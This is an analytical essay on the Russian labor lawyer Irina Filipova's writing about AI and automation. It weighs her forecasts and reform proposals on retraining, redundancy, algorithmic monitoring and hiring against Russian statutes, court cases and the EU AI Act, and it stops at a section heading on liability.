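# Irina Filipova on artificial intelligence, automation and Russian labor law

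## Who is Irina Filipova, and why does she think labor law must change?

Irina Anatolyevna Filipova is a Russian labor lawyer who writes about how artificial intelligence, robots and other digital technologies affect employment, and how Russian labor law should adapt. She is an associate professor in the Department of Labor and Environmental Law at Lobachevsky State University of Nizhny Novgorod and holds a Candidate of Legal Sciences degree, which is close to a PhD. She also heads a Central Asian research center on AI regulation in Uzbekistan, according to Samarkand State University's *Participation in research summer schools on artificial intelligence and law*, a notice about events in July 2024. Begishev and Tomashevski (2025) rank her among the best-known lawyers in the field, in Russia and abroad, in *New studies on the legal regulation of artificial intelligence*, a review of three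 recent books. Kirill Tomashevski, a law professor in Kazan, is also her co-author, so the ranking may not be impartial.

Her writing on the subject goes back at least to 2018, when she still worked in the university's civil law department. In *Legal regulation of labour 2020* (2018) she predicted serious changes to labor legislation within a few years, and in *Robot worker* (2019) she treated the legal recognition of robots as employees as a logical next step. Her main works on labor came after that:

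- *Transformation of the Legal Regulation of Labor in the Digital Society* (2019), a monograph of 89 pages that surveys the literature and forecasts changes in the principles of labor law.
- *Labor Law: Challenges of the Information Society* (2020), an article that goes through the Labor Code area by area.
- *The Impact of Digital Technologies on Labor* (2021), a longer monograph. Tomashevski (2022), in a review of the book, counted nine chapters, most of them about particular technologies, and complained that platform work got two pages and the conclusion half a page. An article in the *Journal of Russian Law*, *Labour Law in the Transition to a Digital Society* (2021), belongs to the same year.
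- *Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Consequences of Its Implementation for Labour Law* (2022), an article with her most testable forecast.
- Two papers with Tomashevski, *The Concept of a Digital Employment Relationship* (2025) and *Metamorphoses of Labor Law Subjects in AI-driven World* (2026), on AI systems as possible workers and employers.

### The employment relationship in Russian law

Article 15 of the Labor Code, Russia's main employment statute since 2001, defines an employment relationship as the legal tie between an employer and a person who has agreed to do a particular job for pay, personally and under the employer's direction. In the 2019 monograph, Filipova adds that if one side breaks its obligations, the other can call on the state to enforce them.

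The code limits working hours and guarantees rest. It also covers workplace safety, workers' personal data (information about an identifiable worker that the employer collects or processes) and compensation for people who lose their jobs. An employer can dismiss someone only on a ground that the law recognizes. The code also regulates social partnership, the Russian term for consultation and bargaining between employers, workers' representatives and the state.

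All of this depends on whether the worker is legally an employee. Filipova's example in the 2020 article is the driver who finds passengers through Yandex or Uber. Such drivers have no employment contract, so the Labor Code does not apply to them. The company ranks them by rating and automatically cuts off those who fall below a threshold. If they were employees, this would amount to dismissal, and the code's limits on dismissal would apply. Russia's platform law of July 2025 keeps these workers under civil law rather than labor law, though *The Federal Law on the Platform Economy* (2026) argues that their position resembles employment.

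### The argument for reform

Lawmakers designed labor law for industrial society, and in the 2020 article Filipova lists conditions they did not foresee: robots that take over an employee's post, jobs whose content changes as software absorbs some of the tasks, and work in virtual or augmented reality. In the 2019 monograph, she acknowledges that mechanization is not new to labor law, but argues that the current change is different in kind because machines, once the worker's tools, now perform some job functions themselves, beside the worker or in the worker's place.

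Monitoring tools are getting better and cheaper, and data can be moved and processed faster. An employer can therefore watch workers constantly, combine the records with outside data, and build a profile that predicts what each worker will do. The Labor Code sets a balance between the interests of the employer, who is the stronger party, and those of the worker. Filipova thinks these tools tip that balance toward the employer without any change to the code.

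Filipova also argues that employers need fewer people, drawing on economists she discusses at length in her 2022 article. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz thought that human labor might become irrelevant to the market within some decades. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguished technology that automates existing tasks from technology that creates new ones, and argued that recent investment had favored automation, which lowers labor's share of income. Michael Webb expected robots to threaten low-skilled work, ordinary software to threaten mid-skilled work, and AI to affect highly skilled workers most. Filipova also cites a 2019 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, which found that forecasts of replacement may be too gloomy and projected that rich countries would have more vacancies than workers for two decades. Together, these sources support concern about wages, inequality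 and routine mid-skilled jobs better than they support a prediction of mass unemployment.

Filipova borrows a point about job protection from the American labor lawyer Cynthia Estlund. Rules that make dismissal difficult and expensive also make workers more expensive relative to machines, which gives employers a reason to automate. This is probably the most interesting step in the argument, since it means that strengthening those rules to prevent displacement (the loss of a job, or most of its tasks, to software or a robot) could speed it up.

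Finally, Filipova argues that Russia cannot opt out. She calls legal limits on technological development a losing strategy, because a country that adopts them will fall behind the leaders. Her support is thin. In the 2019 monograph she points to Russian laws and state programs that encourage digital technology. These are evidence of what the government wants, but they do not show that a country with stricter rules on automation at work would lose ground, or how much.

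She does not want to leave employers unrestricted either. The 2019 monograph ends by saying that labor law can either accompany the technological shift or obstruct it and make it more painful. In the 2020 article, she wanted legislation to slow the pace of change so that workers have time to adjust. The two views can be reconciled, but only by explaining when useful delay becomes harmful obstruction, which she does not do.

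### Principles that may turn against workers

Filipova expects that if the workplace changes this much, the principles of labor law will change along with its detailed rules. She writes that principles are the most stable part of a legal system, but that their content changes with the relations they govern. Article 2 of the Labor Code lists about twenty principles. In section 4.3 of the 2019 monograph, she mainly uses the shorter list in the International Labour Organization's 1998 declaration: freedom of association and collective bargaining, the abolition of forced labor, the prohibition of child labor, and non-discrimination.

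She sets out four stages of technological change, which overlap with the calendar only loosely:

| Stage | What happens | Her timing in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial replacement | Programs and robots take over some of an employee's functions | Already under way |
| Restructured markets | Breakthrough technologies spread, platforms reshape industries, and workers with neural implants appear | The 2020s and 2030s |
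| Shared workplaces | People work beside "smart" robots that the law recognizes as subjects of labor law | Possible by 2030–2035 |
| Displacement | "Smart" robots push human workers out | No date |

Non-discrimination becomes harder to ensure once neural implants spread. Russian law ties equal opportunity for promotion to productivity. An employee whose implant gives faster reactions or a direct link to machinery may be more productive, and an employer who prefers that person is following the current principle. Filipova therefore thinks that workers without implants may one day need protection from discrimination. In her view, banning elective implants would not solve the problem, because it would discriminate against people who want them without a medical reason. Banning all implants would deprive disabled workers of a means of living on equal terms.

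If robots had legal rights, the same principle would favor the more efficient robot over the person. Freedom of association would also become awkward, because robots with employees' rights could join trade unions. She concludes that both principles, as now worded, would start to work against people.

The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether its conditions are met. The second half requires lawmakers to make robots subjects of law, and Tomashevski and Filipova acknowledged in 2026 that every jurisdiction still treats AI systems as objects. The part about implants doesn't require this change, because the people concerned are already employees. It requires only that enough of them have devices that matter at work.

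### What Russia's AI strategy contains on labor

In October 2019 the Russian president approved a National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030, and Filipova's 2022 article is largely about what it implies for work. The government amended the strategy in February 2024, but her analysis concerns the original. The strategy's first principle is the protection of human rights, and it specifically mentions the right to work and people's chance to acquire the skills they need in a digital economy. Its priorities include the automation of routine production, robotic systems, fewer people in dangerous processes, and the use of AI to recruit, train and schedule staff.

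The strategy calls for rules on how people and AI systems interact, but warns against excessive regulation that would slow adoption. It would let AI systems make certain decisions, but not those that could infringe citizens' rights and lawful interests. It also encourages employers to train staff in AI and to tell people about retraining. Filipova infers that the state has committed itself to changes that will unavoidably affect employment, and has left labor lawyers to work out how to protect workers.

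Filipova's own material gives a reason to think the change is less urgent. Alongside the strategy, the government published technology plans, which it calls roadmaps. The robotics roadmap lists the technological replacement of occupations as a social risk, but the economic barriers it lists include the small size of the Russian market and the unprofitability of industrial robots for Russian producers. Filipova reports this and moves on to the plan for new production technologies, which is supposed to remove such obstacles. The barriers deserve more attention in a forecast about Russian workers, because robots that lose money will not take many jobs, whatever the government intends.

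### Three paths and a five-year forecast

In the 2022 article, Filipova describes two extremes and a middle course for labor law. Lawmakers could keep the existing code with only cosmetic changes, hoping to preserve workers' current guarantees, or they could quickly rebuild the field around entirely new institutions to reduce future risks. She considers both extremes unlikely. A largely unchanged code would lose influence over what happens in workplaces, so legislators who want it to stay relevant will have to adapt it. Rapid rebuilding goes against the conservative nature of law and the social purpose of labor law, which is to protect the weaker party.

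Filipova favors modernizing the present labor code, keeping its protective character and adding limits on the extra power that AI gives employers. She thinks the main changes are needed in working time, safety, retraining and compensation, and personal data. In the *Journal of Russian Law*, she also warns against labor law that leaves employers and workers no room for discretion, and she wants to strengthen the private-law principles that leave some matters to agreement between them.

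This prediction is hard to get wrong, because almost any moderate amendment would count as the middle course. Her reason for ruling out frozen law shows only that freezing it would be a mistake. Legislators may still do so, since they often leave ineffective rules in place.

After describing the three paths, she adds in a single sentence that keeping the balance between "people and machines" will fall mostly outside labor law. The labor code can regulate how employers treat their staff, but it can do little for people whom no one hires. She does not say which measures would be needed instead. In her 2019 monograph she had reported proposals for robot taxes and an unconditional basic income, which are at least the right kind of measure. Her remark also implies that her own reforms would have a limited effect, even if Russia adopted all of them.

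The 2022 article ends with a forecast. Within five years, she expected, labor legislation would acquire at least four kinds of rule:

- limits on the use of AI in hiring;
- greater liability for employers who use AI to monitor workers, even where the worker was at fault;
- barriers to the arbitrary replacement of workers by AI systems;
- regulation of the online platforms that connect workers with those who are in fact their employers.

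Filipova called the liability proposal disputable in her 2020 article, but two years later she lists it among the minimum changes to expect, without explaining why she changed her mind.

The deadline for Filipova's five-year forecast depends on the date we count from. The journal received the manuscript on 16 January 2020, recommended it for print on 10 December 2021 and published it in the first issue of 2022. Five years from submission ended in January 2025, while five years from acceptance end in December 2026, and from publication in early 2027. The later dates are fairer because she could have changed "five years" after submission but kept it. The forecast cites a law she looked up in March 2020, and she updated other references as late as January 2022. A later start also makes the forecast easier, because she had seen two more years of events.

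Filipova also does not limit her forecast to Russia, and her example of a restriction on AI in hiring is an Illinois law that was already in force. If a law anywhere counts, part of the forecast had come true before she published it. Counting only Russian laws is a stricter test, and a more useful one because her subject is the Labor Code.

### How she works

Filipova uses the methods of a legal scholar. She compares statutes and policy documents across countries, reads forecasts by economists and other lawyers, and reasons about which rules will fail and what might replace them. She calls this last part legal modeling and legal forecasting. The 2026 paper also lists dialectics and statistical techniques among its methods, though its statistics come from other people's work.

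This is a good way to find gaps. One can read the code, see that it has nothing on a given practice, and learn what another country has tried. But much of what she compares in the 2022 article is strategy and recommendations: an American executive order, a Chinese development plan, and the advice of a European expert group that wanted individual training accounts and social protection regardless of employment status. These documents record intentions, so they cannot show whether a rule works once employers have to follow it.

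The method is even weaker for judging how large the effects are. She has not surveyed Russian employers or counted the workers whom AI has displaced, and the economists she cites wrote mostly about the United States and Western Europe. Some of her figures also need care. In the 2020 article, she cited the International Labour Organization for the claim that more than half of all workers are in atypical employment, and gave platform work as her example. Tomashevski and Filipova later quote the organization's estimate for platform work alone, which is 3 to 5 percent of employment in most countries.

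Her forecasts therefore work best as conditional claims that if employers adopt a certain technology on a large scale, a certain rule will stop protecting anyone. A lawyer can check the effect on the rule by reading the statute, but whether employers will adopt the technology is an empirical question, and there she depends on the forecasts of others. She has become more explicit about this over time, though not quite consistently. In their 2025 paper, she and Tomashevski proposed adding rules on digital employment to the legislation, while in their 2026 paper they describe their ideas as an invitation to scholarly debate, not a proposal for immediate amendment.

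## What should employers owe workers whose jobs are automated?

The highest displacement forecast in Filipova's 2020 article is that 40 to 50 percent of existing jobs could disappear within 15 years. Filipova took it from a 2018 book by Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former Google executive. Filipova's 2019 monograph quotes Lee's 2017 prediction that AI would be able to replace half of human occupations within ten years. That prediction is about what AI can do, and employers may take much longer to use it or may use it to get more done with the same staff.

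Other figures in the monograph should have made her more cautious. Estimates of worldwide job losses by 2030 ranged from 2 million to 2 billion. She also wrote that McKinsey had found technology could automate about half of all jobs, when McKinsey's figure was for work activities. She still concluded that the right question was how fast robots would replace most workers, not whether they would.

The economists Filipova cites in her 2022 article only partly support that view. Korinek and Stiglitz were writing about changes over decades, and Acemoglu and Restrepo treated the tilt toward automation as a choice, which implies that it could go differently. Filipova also draws on the 2019 MIT report by David Autor, David Mindell and Elisabeth Reynolds, who noted that robots cost more than software and are harder to fit into a workplace, so companies tried to fill vacancies with people first. The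 three researchers expected labor shortages and cheaper robots to change this. All these works date from 2018 to 2020, before generative AI could do what it now does in an office.

### What the Russian figures show

Russia's immediate problem is a shortage of workers. VNII Truda, the labor ministry's research institute, expects 10.1 million people to leave employment between 2025 and 2029 while total demand for workers grows by 0.8 million, so employers would have 10.9 million places to fill. It published these projections in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Labor in Russia* (2025), a set of slides for the Network of BRICS Scientific Research Institutes of Labor. According to the Russian news site www1.ru, Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova has said there are about 18 vacancies for every unemployed person.

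The institute's estimates of displacement are hard to reconcile. In the slides, it put 9 to 23 percent of workers at risk of "mass and partial" displacement. www1.ru's *Not a robot from the factory, but an AI from the office* reports that the institute gave an average of about 7.5 percent at a round table in the upper house of parliament. This figure covers people who may lose their jobs or see their duties change seriously "in the coming years", though the article's subheading calls them potential job losses. Both estimates combine two groups that labor law treats differently.

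Golikova's own figure is for total demand for staff, which she said could fall by 10 percent if Russia realizes 30 percent of the potential of AI and other new technologies. The labor ministry and Sberbank calculated this across 900 occupational groups, drawing on foreign research. Sberbank is a large AI developer, so it has an interest in a high estimate. With this many vacancies, employers could make much of the reduction by cutting unfilled posts before anyone lost a job. Both the 7.5 and 10 percent figures come from news reports of officials' remarks, without a published method, so they deserve less confidence than their precision suggests.

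Russia has about 74 million people in work, and 7.5 percent of them is about 5.5 million, roughly half the number the institute expects to leave employment by 2029. Judging by numbers alone, the economy could absorb that many displaced workers, but a clerk who loses a job to software may find plenty of vacancies and be suited to few of them. VNII Truda puts the risk of replacement at 82 percent for office workers and 37 percent for unskilled workers, while it thinks AI can make up only 19 percent of the labor shortage in construction and 10 percent in hotels and food services.

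None of this refutes Lee's forecast, because its 15 years are not over. Few Russian workers use AI so far. In 62 percent of the organizations that VNII Truda surveyed, no more than 5 percent of staff used it, so the effects could grow a good deal. But for now the figures support helping people change jobs more than keeping them in the jobs they have.

### Retraining, notice and consent

In the 2019 monograph, Filipova found nothing in the Labor Code to stop an employer from investing in robots and then cutting staff. Article 81 allows redundancy, and the courts accept economic reasons for it. The employer has to offer the worker any suitable vacancy, which she considered insufficient. The code also requires notice and severance pay. Her proposals, mostly from the 2020 article, would add to these duties:

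| Proposal | What the Labor Code already requires | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or help finding work | An offer of suitable vacancies; the employer generally decides whether to train | The employer could not dismiss a worker replaced by AI without one or the other |
| Advance notice | Two months' personal notice of redundancy | Earlier information about coming changes, with no period specified |
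| Approval by workers' representatives | Notice to the union, and consultation when its members face redundancy | Representatives could block the replacement of staff by AI |
| Workforce consent to jobs beside robots | No general requirement | The employer could not create such jobs without consent |

The employer would bear the initial burden in every case, through training costs or delay. Filipova does not say how much training an employer must fund, whether the worker receives wages during training, or whether small firms are exempt. One reasonable argument for charging employers is that they keep the savings from automation. But they would probably pass on some of the cost through lower pay, higher prices or fewer hires, and they have little reason to train people well for someone else's business. Her wording also lets employers choose between retraining workers and helping them find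 work, and that help could amount to a list of vacancies. France, which she cites as a model, required employers to draw up a plan for adapting staff to change and to retrain staff using the employers' own resources.

Retraining may also come too late. Sergey Roshchin, vice-rector of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, told the round table that workers who cannot use AI will lose out to workers who can, www1.ru reported. In that case another person takes the job, so a duty to retrain workers replaced by AI would never apply. Two months' notice also usually comes after the employer has bought the system, and would help more if employers gave notice when they decided to buy.

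Approval is the most drastic of the four. Filipova's precedent is American. In 2019 she reported that some federal courts and the National Labor Relations Board required employers to bargain over technology that affects union members' working conditions. A duty to bargain is weaker than a duty to obtain approval, because the employer can still go ahead if talks fail. In the 2022 article, she describes the aim as restraining employers who push workers out to gain a competitive advantage from rapid adoption. She would stop only "arbitrary" replacement, but she does not define the word or say what happens in workplaces without a representative body.

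The consent rule for jobs beside robots seems poorly targeted. It applies when an employer creates a job, even if nobody loses one, so it would burden the kind of technology that Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted more of. If the concern is safety, a safety standard would address it directly.

### A two-hour working day

Russian law already requires employers to provide certain guarantees to workers they make redundant, and a court recently applied this to a worker replaced by AI. The law firm KKMP describes the case (no. 33-34099/2025) in *Challenges of Digitalization in Labor Relations* (2026), a summary of its lawyers' commentary for the legal news site Pravo.ru. An employer handed an employee's duties to AI and offered a choice between resigning and working two hours a day for less pay. The employee refused, and the employer ended the contract, citing changed working conditions. The court found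 that the employer had really cut the job and had not provided those guarantees.

The distinction affects what the employer may do and how much the worker is paid on leaving. When organizational or technological conditions change, Article 74 lets an employer change the terms of a contract, but not the worker's job function. A worker who refuses the new terms, and for whom there is no other suitable post, leaves with two weeks' average pay. Redundancy under Article 81 applies when the employer removes the post or reduces the number of staff. The worker then gets a month's average pay, and up to two months more if they stay out of work. An employer who could treat a lost job as a change of hours would avoid most of that severance pay.

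Article 74 also has a rule close to these facts. If an employer introduces part-time work to avoid mass dismissals and a worker refuses it, the worker's dismissal counts as redundancy. It is unclear from KKMP's account whether the court relied on this rule. Elena Poleva, one of the firm's lawyers, argues that bringing in AI that can perform an employee's functions is not a change in technological working conditions. KKMP does not attribute this reading to the court. If judges adopt it, employers will not be able to use Article 74 for this purpose.

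A law firm's summary is weaker evidence than the judgment. The OECD's *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Worker Replaced by AI* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, partly supports the law firm's summary. It describes a purchasing manager at a Moscow textile company who refused shorter hours and lower pay after AI took over her duties. A court reinstated her with compensation. This is probably the same dispute, but the entry gives no case number and its summary is AI-generated.

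Even if such a worker won her case completely and was reinstated, the employer could still dismiss her by following the redundancy procedure properly, with two months' notice, an offer of any suitable vacancies, and severance pay. Filipova's rules would also require the employer to provide retraining or help with finding work, and to get the approval of workers' representatives before replacing the worker. In a country short of staff, the retraining could be worth more to a purchasing manager than the severance pay.

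Foreign courts have ruled both for and against workers whose jobs were taken over by AI. A tech company in Hangzhou tried to move a quality assurance supervisor to a lower post with a 40 percent pay cut after AI took over his work, and ended his contract when he refused. He won in arbitration and in two courts, according to OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). But the Rome Labor Court upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer whose role AI tools had made redundant during a reorganization, according to OECD's *Italian Court Rules AI-Driven Employee Dismissal Lawful* (2026).

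### Working beside robots

Other workers will keep their jobs and share the workplace with machines. Robots need no breaks, sleep or sick leave, and Filipova expects employers to overload the people who work beside them. Someone who supervises a continuous automated process may also have to watch it after hours, so that working time has no clear end. She wants stronger rules on working time, rest and output norms. Her concern about output norms is reasonable, because Article 160 of the Labor Code ties them to the current level of equipment and lets employers revise them when new machinery arrives. But she proposes no maximum pace or minimum break, so it is hard to say what the new rules would require.

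Her safety proposals cover physical danger and stress. A software fault or a hacker can make a robot move unexpectedly, and a robot that learns on the job may behave in ways its operators did not foresee. Keeping people at a set distance helps only while the robot stays where it should. In the 2019 monograph, Filipova adds that discipline and retraining can stop a person from repeating a mistake but do not work on robots, so employers need preventive measures. Prevention is sensible, but her reason for it is odd, since she says elsewhere in the book that robots can be "retrained" much faster than people.

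Contact with robots, or having to keep up with them, can cause stress. Filipova cites research linking highly automated work to muscle and joint complaints through inactivity and stress, so automating heavy lifting does not eliminate injuries. She also cites experiments in which people were more comfortable with robots that resembled them, though that finding is of little use in drafting a labor code.

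Filipova wrote in 2019 that international technical standards already covered the physical risks in some detail, while the psychosocial risks remained largely unregulated. But she also notes that Russia has had a national standard on managing psychosocial risk at work since December 2014. That standard is guidance, and employers can generally ignore it. Making parts of the existing standards binding would be a smaller reform than writing new ones, and probably more useful.

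### Estlund's objection

All these duties make it more expensive to employ people. In the 2020 article, Filipova cites Estlund's warning that expensive dismissal encourages employers to automate, but later in the article she proposes making dismissal more expensive.

How much the objection matters depends on whether the employer already has someone in the job. Suppose a worker costs 1.2 million rubles a year and software that could do the job costs 1 million. Switching would save 600,000 rubles over three years. If retraining and severance cost 700,000, the employer keeps the worker, and the rule has protected the job. Now suppose the post is new and the software costs 1.3 million a year. The worker is 300,000 cheaper over three years, but an employer who expects to owe 700,000 when the job ends will buy the software, so the rule has kept someone from being hired.

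The duties Filipova proposes for employers are narrower than general protection against dismissal, because most apply only when AI replaces the worker. They add little to the cost of hiring someone whose job the employer does not expect to automate. But they give employers a reason to present replacing a worker with AI as ordinary cost-cutting, and she offers no test for telling the two apart. Russian employers also may not need to dismiss anyone. With 10.1 million people expected to leave employment by 2029, a company can install software as its staff retire without owing anyone retraining.

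In 2022, Filipova quoted Estlund again, this time for the view that making companies more liable to workers does not solve the problem of automation. She used the quotation to show that some scholars consider reform urgent. Her own conclusion includes greater employer liability and new duties toward replaced workers, but she does not explain how these would avoid Estlund's criticism.

Estlund proposed moving some of the cost of protecting workers away from employers. Filipova could have built a similar proposal on the robot taxes and basic income she discussed in 2019, but neither is among the labor-law changes she later proposed. A tax on automation that paid for retraining would charge employers for replacing people without making people more expensive to hire. It would also apply when employers automate a job after someone retires. The tax authorities would still have to decide when software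 has replaced a worker, a question that Filipova's rules also leave open.

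## How far may employers use algorithms to hire, watch and manage people?

Algorithmic management means using software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers, with or without a human decision. In Filipova's account, it starts with cameras, sensors, fitness bracelets, phone apps and programs on work computers, which record where people are and what they do. Software turns these records into a predictive profile of each worker, then either advises a manager to take preventive measures or acts by itself.

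Unlike an ordinary time clock, this software makes predictions about workers. If a warehouse worker slows down for three weeks and reads job advertisements at lunch, the software might classify her as likely to leave, and her manager might then give a training place to someone else. She has broken no rule, and she may never find out why she missed the course.

Filipova's main example is Amazon. Her 2022 article draws on a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute at New York University, which described software that set warehouse workers' productivity targets and kept changing them. Workers who missed the targets faced discipline, and many warehouses automated dismissals. Amazon told The Verge in 2019 that supervisors could override the system, so calling the dismissals "automatic" may be too strong, although an override does little to protect workers if supervisors rarely use it. Filipova acknowledges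 that Russian and European law would not allow such dismissals. Her example shows what some employers do when the law allows it, but she gives no Russian equivalent.

The 2019 monograph also discusses gamification, the use of points, badges and rankings to make work resemble a game. Filipova reports that employers use it in recruitment, training and repetitive jobs, partly because they found younger staff hard to engage. Economists she cites credit it with higher productivity and fewer conflicts, while other researchers warn that external rewards destroy people's own motivation. Because ranking employees requires a constant record of what they do, gamification is also a form of monitoring. Filipova proposes no specific rule for it. The simplest would be to treat game scores like any other performance record, since taking part is hardly voluntary once bonuses depend on the scores.

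### Hiring and emotion recognition

Filipova's model for limiting AI in hiring is the Illinois law on video interviews that she cited in her forecast. Before using AI to assess recorded interviews, an employer must explain how the system works and which characteristics it evaluates, and must get the applicant's consent. The law does not require the employer to offer another kind of interview, so an applicant who refuses may no longer be considered, and one who needs the job has little choice but to consent.

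An explanation also does little to reveal discrimination, because each applicant sees only their own result. Someone has to compare the results of many applicants to find out whether a system rejects older women more often than equally qualified younger men. In the monograph, Filipova points out that people choose an algorithm's criteria, and that bad design or inaccurate data can lead to discriminatory decisions. Illinois has since amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment from January 2026, and this protection does not depend on consent.

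Russia already had something close to the Illinois rule. Article 16 of its 2006 law on personal data prohibits decisions that affect a person's rights if they rest solely on automated processing, unless the person consents in writing or federal law allows it. Whoever makes the decision must explain the procedure and its possible legal consequences, and consider any objection within 30 days. These rules cover job applicants as well as employees. The Labor Code also entitles a rejected applicant to a written reason on request. Unlike Article 16, the Illinois law also covers AI that only assists a human recruiter, which is probably the more common arrangement.

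Filipova also wants limits on systems that claim to recognize the emotions, mental health or other inner states of applicants and workers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than she asked by banning AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the safety exception could still allow some of the brain-wave-tracking headgear she worries about. Russia's Labor Code generally bars employers from collecting data on workers' health unless a law permits it. That rule should cover a diagnosis of depression, but it less clearly covers a guess that someone is bored or angry.

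### What Article 86 prohibits

In her 2020 article, Filipova says that Russia has no legal measures to regulate monitoring by modern technology. Elsewhere in the same article, she says that the existing limits are ineffective against it. The second claim is easier to defend, because chapter 14 of the Labor Code has protected workers' personal data since long before she wrote. She does not discuss Article 86, the chapter's central provision, which bears on almost every step of algorithmic management:

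- An employer may process workers' data only for listed purposes, such as complying with the law, keeping people safe, protecting property, and checking the quantity and quality of work.
- Data should come from the worker. If an employer can get it only from a third party, the worker must receive notice and agree in writing.
- When making decisions that affect a worker's interests, an employer may not rely on personal data obtained solely through automated processing or electronic means.
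- Workers must not give up their right to keep their data private.

The rule on outside data directly conflicts with the profiles Filipova describes, which draw on external databases. An employer who secretly adds someone's social media posts to a profile is probably already breaking that rule.

The rule on automated data is harder to apply because it depends on where the data came from, not on how much thought a person gave to the decision. Read broadly, it would stop a manager from punishing lateness if the only evidence was an electronic door log, even after a week of careful thought. On a narrow reading, any other piece of evidence would satisfy the rule. Article 193 requires an employer to ask for a written explanation before disciplining someone, so the file will usually contain something that did not come from a machine. On the narrow reading, Article 86 therefore blocks a dismissal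 that software carries out alone, but not one that a manager approves without checking.

It may matter more for decisions that need no disciplinary procedure, such as who gets the best shifts or a discretionary bonus. These clearly affect a worker's interests, and the file may contain only a score. Article 89 entitles workers to see their data and learn how the employer processes it. They can also attach their own view to any data that evaluates them, which should include a performance score. But few workers will ask to see a score if they don't know it exists.

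The International Labour Organization's 1997 code of practice on workers' data was clearer. It advised against basing decisions about a worker solely on automated processing, and against using electronic monitoring as the only factor in evaluating performance. Rewording Article 86 along these lines, and requiring employers to tell workers when software has scored them, would be a smaller reform than the new restrictions Filipova proposes. If the law also required managers to review the case, the reform would cover those who merely approve what the software recommends.

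The EU AI Act takes this approach for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor workers. Chiara Cristofolini (2026), in *The European Union Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that employers must follow the provider's instructions and appoint a qualified person to oversee the system. She sees a gap in the rules because employers must inform trade unions about a new high-risk system but do not have to consult them beforehand. EU countries may add stronger protections. These duties start later than the ban on emotion recognition, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

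Human oversight can be cursory in practice. Someone who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Still, the European rule makes someone responsible for checking, which Article 86 does not. Filipova knows these rules well. Tomashevski and Filipova (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, labour and society*, reviewed a European book that examines the act in detail, and they favor a human-centered approach to AI at work.

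| What Filipova wants | Russian law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and consent before AI assesses an applicant | Both, in general, for fully automated decisions | Notice that the employer is using high-risk AI, but no consent rule |
| Limits on emotion recognition | Limits on collecting health data | A ban at work, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Limits on monitoring and data mining | Listed purposes, and consent for data from third parties | Human oversight and other duties for high-risk AI |
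| Separation of work from private time | Contact with remote workers counts as working time | No specific rule |

### Is there a less intrusive way?

Russian courts allow employers to monitor work computers. As Filipova summarizes the law, monitoring is unlawful only if the employer uses prohibited devices, gives no warning, or watches something clearly unrelated to the job. The European Court of Human Rights also asks whether the employer chose an effective method that intrudes as little as possible. According to the labor lawyer Elena Sychenko, whom Filipova cites, Russian courts start from the employer's right to check on workers and do not examine whether other measures would have worked.

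A company that fears staff will copy its customer list could block file transfers or record every screen all day. A Russian court would ask whether the staff knew about the recording. Under the European approach, the company would also have to explain why blocking transfers was not enough. This is the most useful contrast in the article because it identifies a specific test that Russian law lacks. Filipova's argument for the test has since lost some legal force, because Russia was bound by the European Convention on Human Rights when she wrote but ceased to be a party in September 2022. Russian lawmakers would now have to write the test into the Labor Code.

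They have instead made some monitoring easier. Since March 2022, the code has expressly allowed employers to record work remotely, by video, audio or other means, to check that it is safe, though workers are entitled to know about the equipment. Filming a crane for safety is reasonable, but the same recording also shows who took a long break, and the employer will be tempted to use that information.

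Removing names from employee data does not guarantee anonymity. In the 2022 article, Filipova warns that data-mining systems can identify people in anonymized records by comparing them with other databases and social networks. Suppose a company studies door logs without names, and one log shows that an employee left early on three particular Thursdays. If only one person on the staff posted photographs from an evening class on those dates, the company can identify that employee. The personal data law defines anonymized data as data that nobody can link to a person without additional information, but employers have plenty of additional information. An effective rule would therefore have to prohibit re-identification or limit how long employers keep detailed records.

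The government's plans work against the limits Filipova proposes. The AI roadmap she examines lists conflicts between data protection law and AI among the obstacles to remove, and it provides for systems that combine data into digital profiles. Russia's first national AI standard, approved in December 2019, defined terms for tools that monitor behavior and predict people's intentions. Filipova describes these measures but does not say how her limits would work under a policy that treats data protection partly as a barrier.

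### Remote work and electronic documents

In 2020, Filipova expected people to be able to sign, change and end employment contracts electronically within a few years. Electronic employment record books had been introduced that January, and an experiment with other electronic personnel documents began in April. A law of November 2021 moved in the direction she expected by adding general rules on electronic personnel documents to the Labor Code. Employers may choose whether to adopt these documents and must pay the costs, and most existing employees could refuse to switch. As adopted, the law still required paper for some documents, including dismissal orders.

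In the monograph, Filipova had more ambitiously proposed smart contracts for short-term jobs and agency work. These programs carry out an agreement automatically once recorded conditions are met. She thought they would guarantee that both sides kept their promises, though she acknowledged that the law did not yet allow them. However, a program can check only what a system has recorded. It can withhold pay for a missed deadline, but it cannot easily judge whether the worker was ill or the employer sent the materials late, and labor law regularly deals with such excuses.

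She expected employers to want more monitoring of remote staff, because they could no longer see whether people were working. She also worried about managers who contact people at any hour and tools that keep collecting data after work. Lawmakers rewrote the remote-work chapter in December 2020, with effect from January 2021. The chapter now covers permanent, temporary and alternating remote work. Time that a remote worker spends in contact with the employer counts as working time.

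This rule only partly helps with constant availability. A remote worker who answers her manager for half an hour on five evenings has worked two and a half extra hours that week and can claim them, but the rule doesn't stop the manager from writing to her. The same amendments let an employer dismiss a remote worker who, without good reason, fails to respond for more than two working days in a row. That is a reasonable limit on unexplained absence, though it may also make people nervous about leaving messages unanswered.

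The amendments set no specific limits on tracking software or on cameras in workers' homes, so only the general rules of chapter 14 apply. But monitoring can also help workers. If an employer logs the messages a worker receives in the evening, the log intrudes on her private time but is also her best evidence of unpaid overtime. A rule that only required employers to collect less data would weaken her claim. A better rule would stop collection outside agreed hours and give workers access to the records of any contact that still takes place.

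### Liability for accidents that software could have predicted

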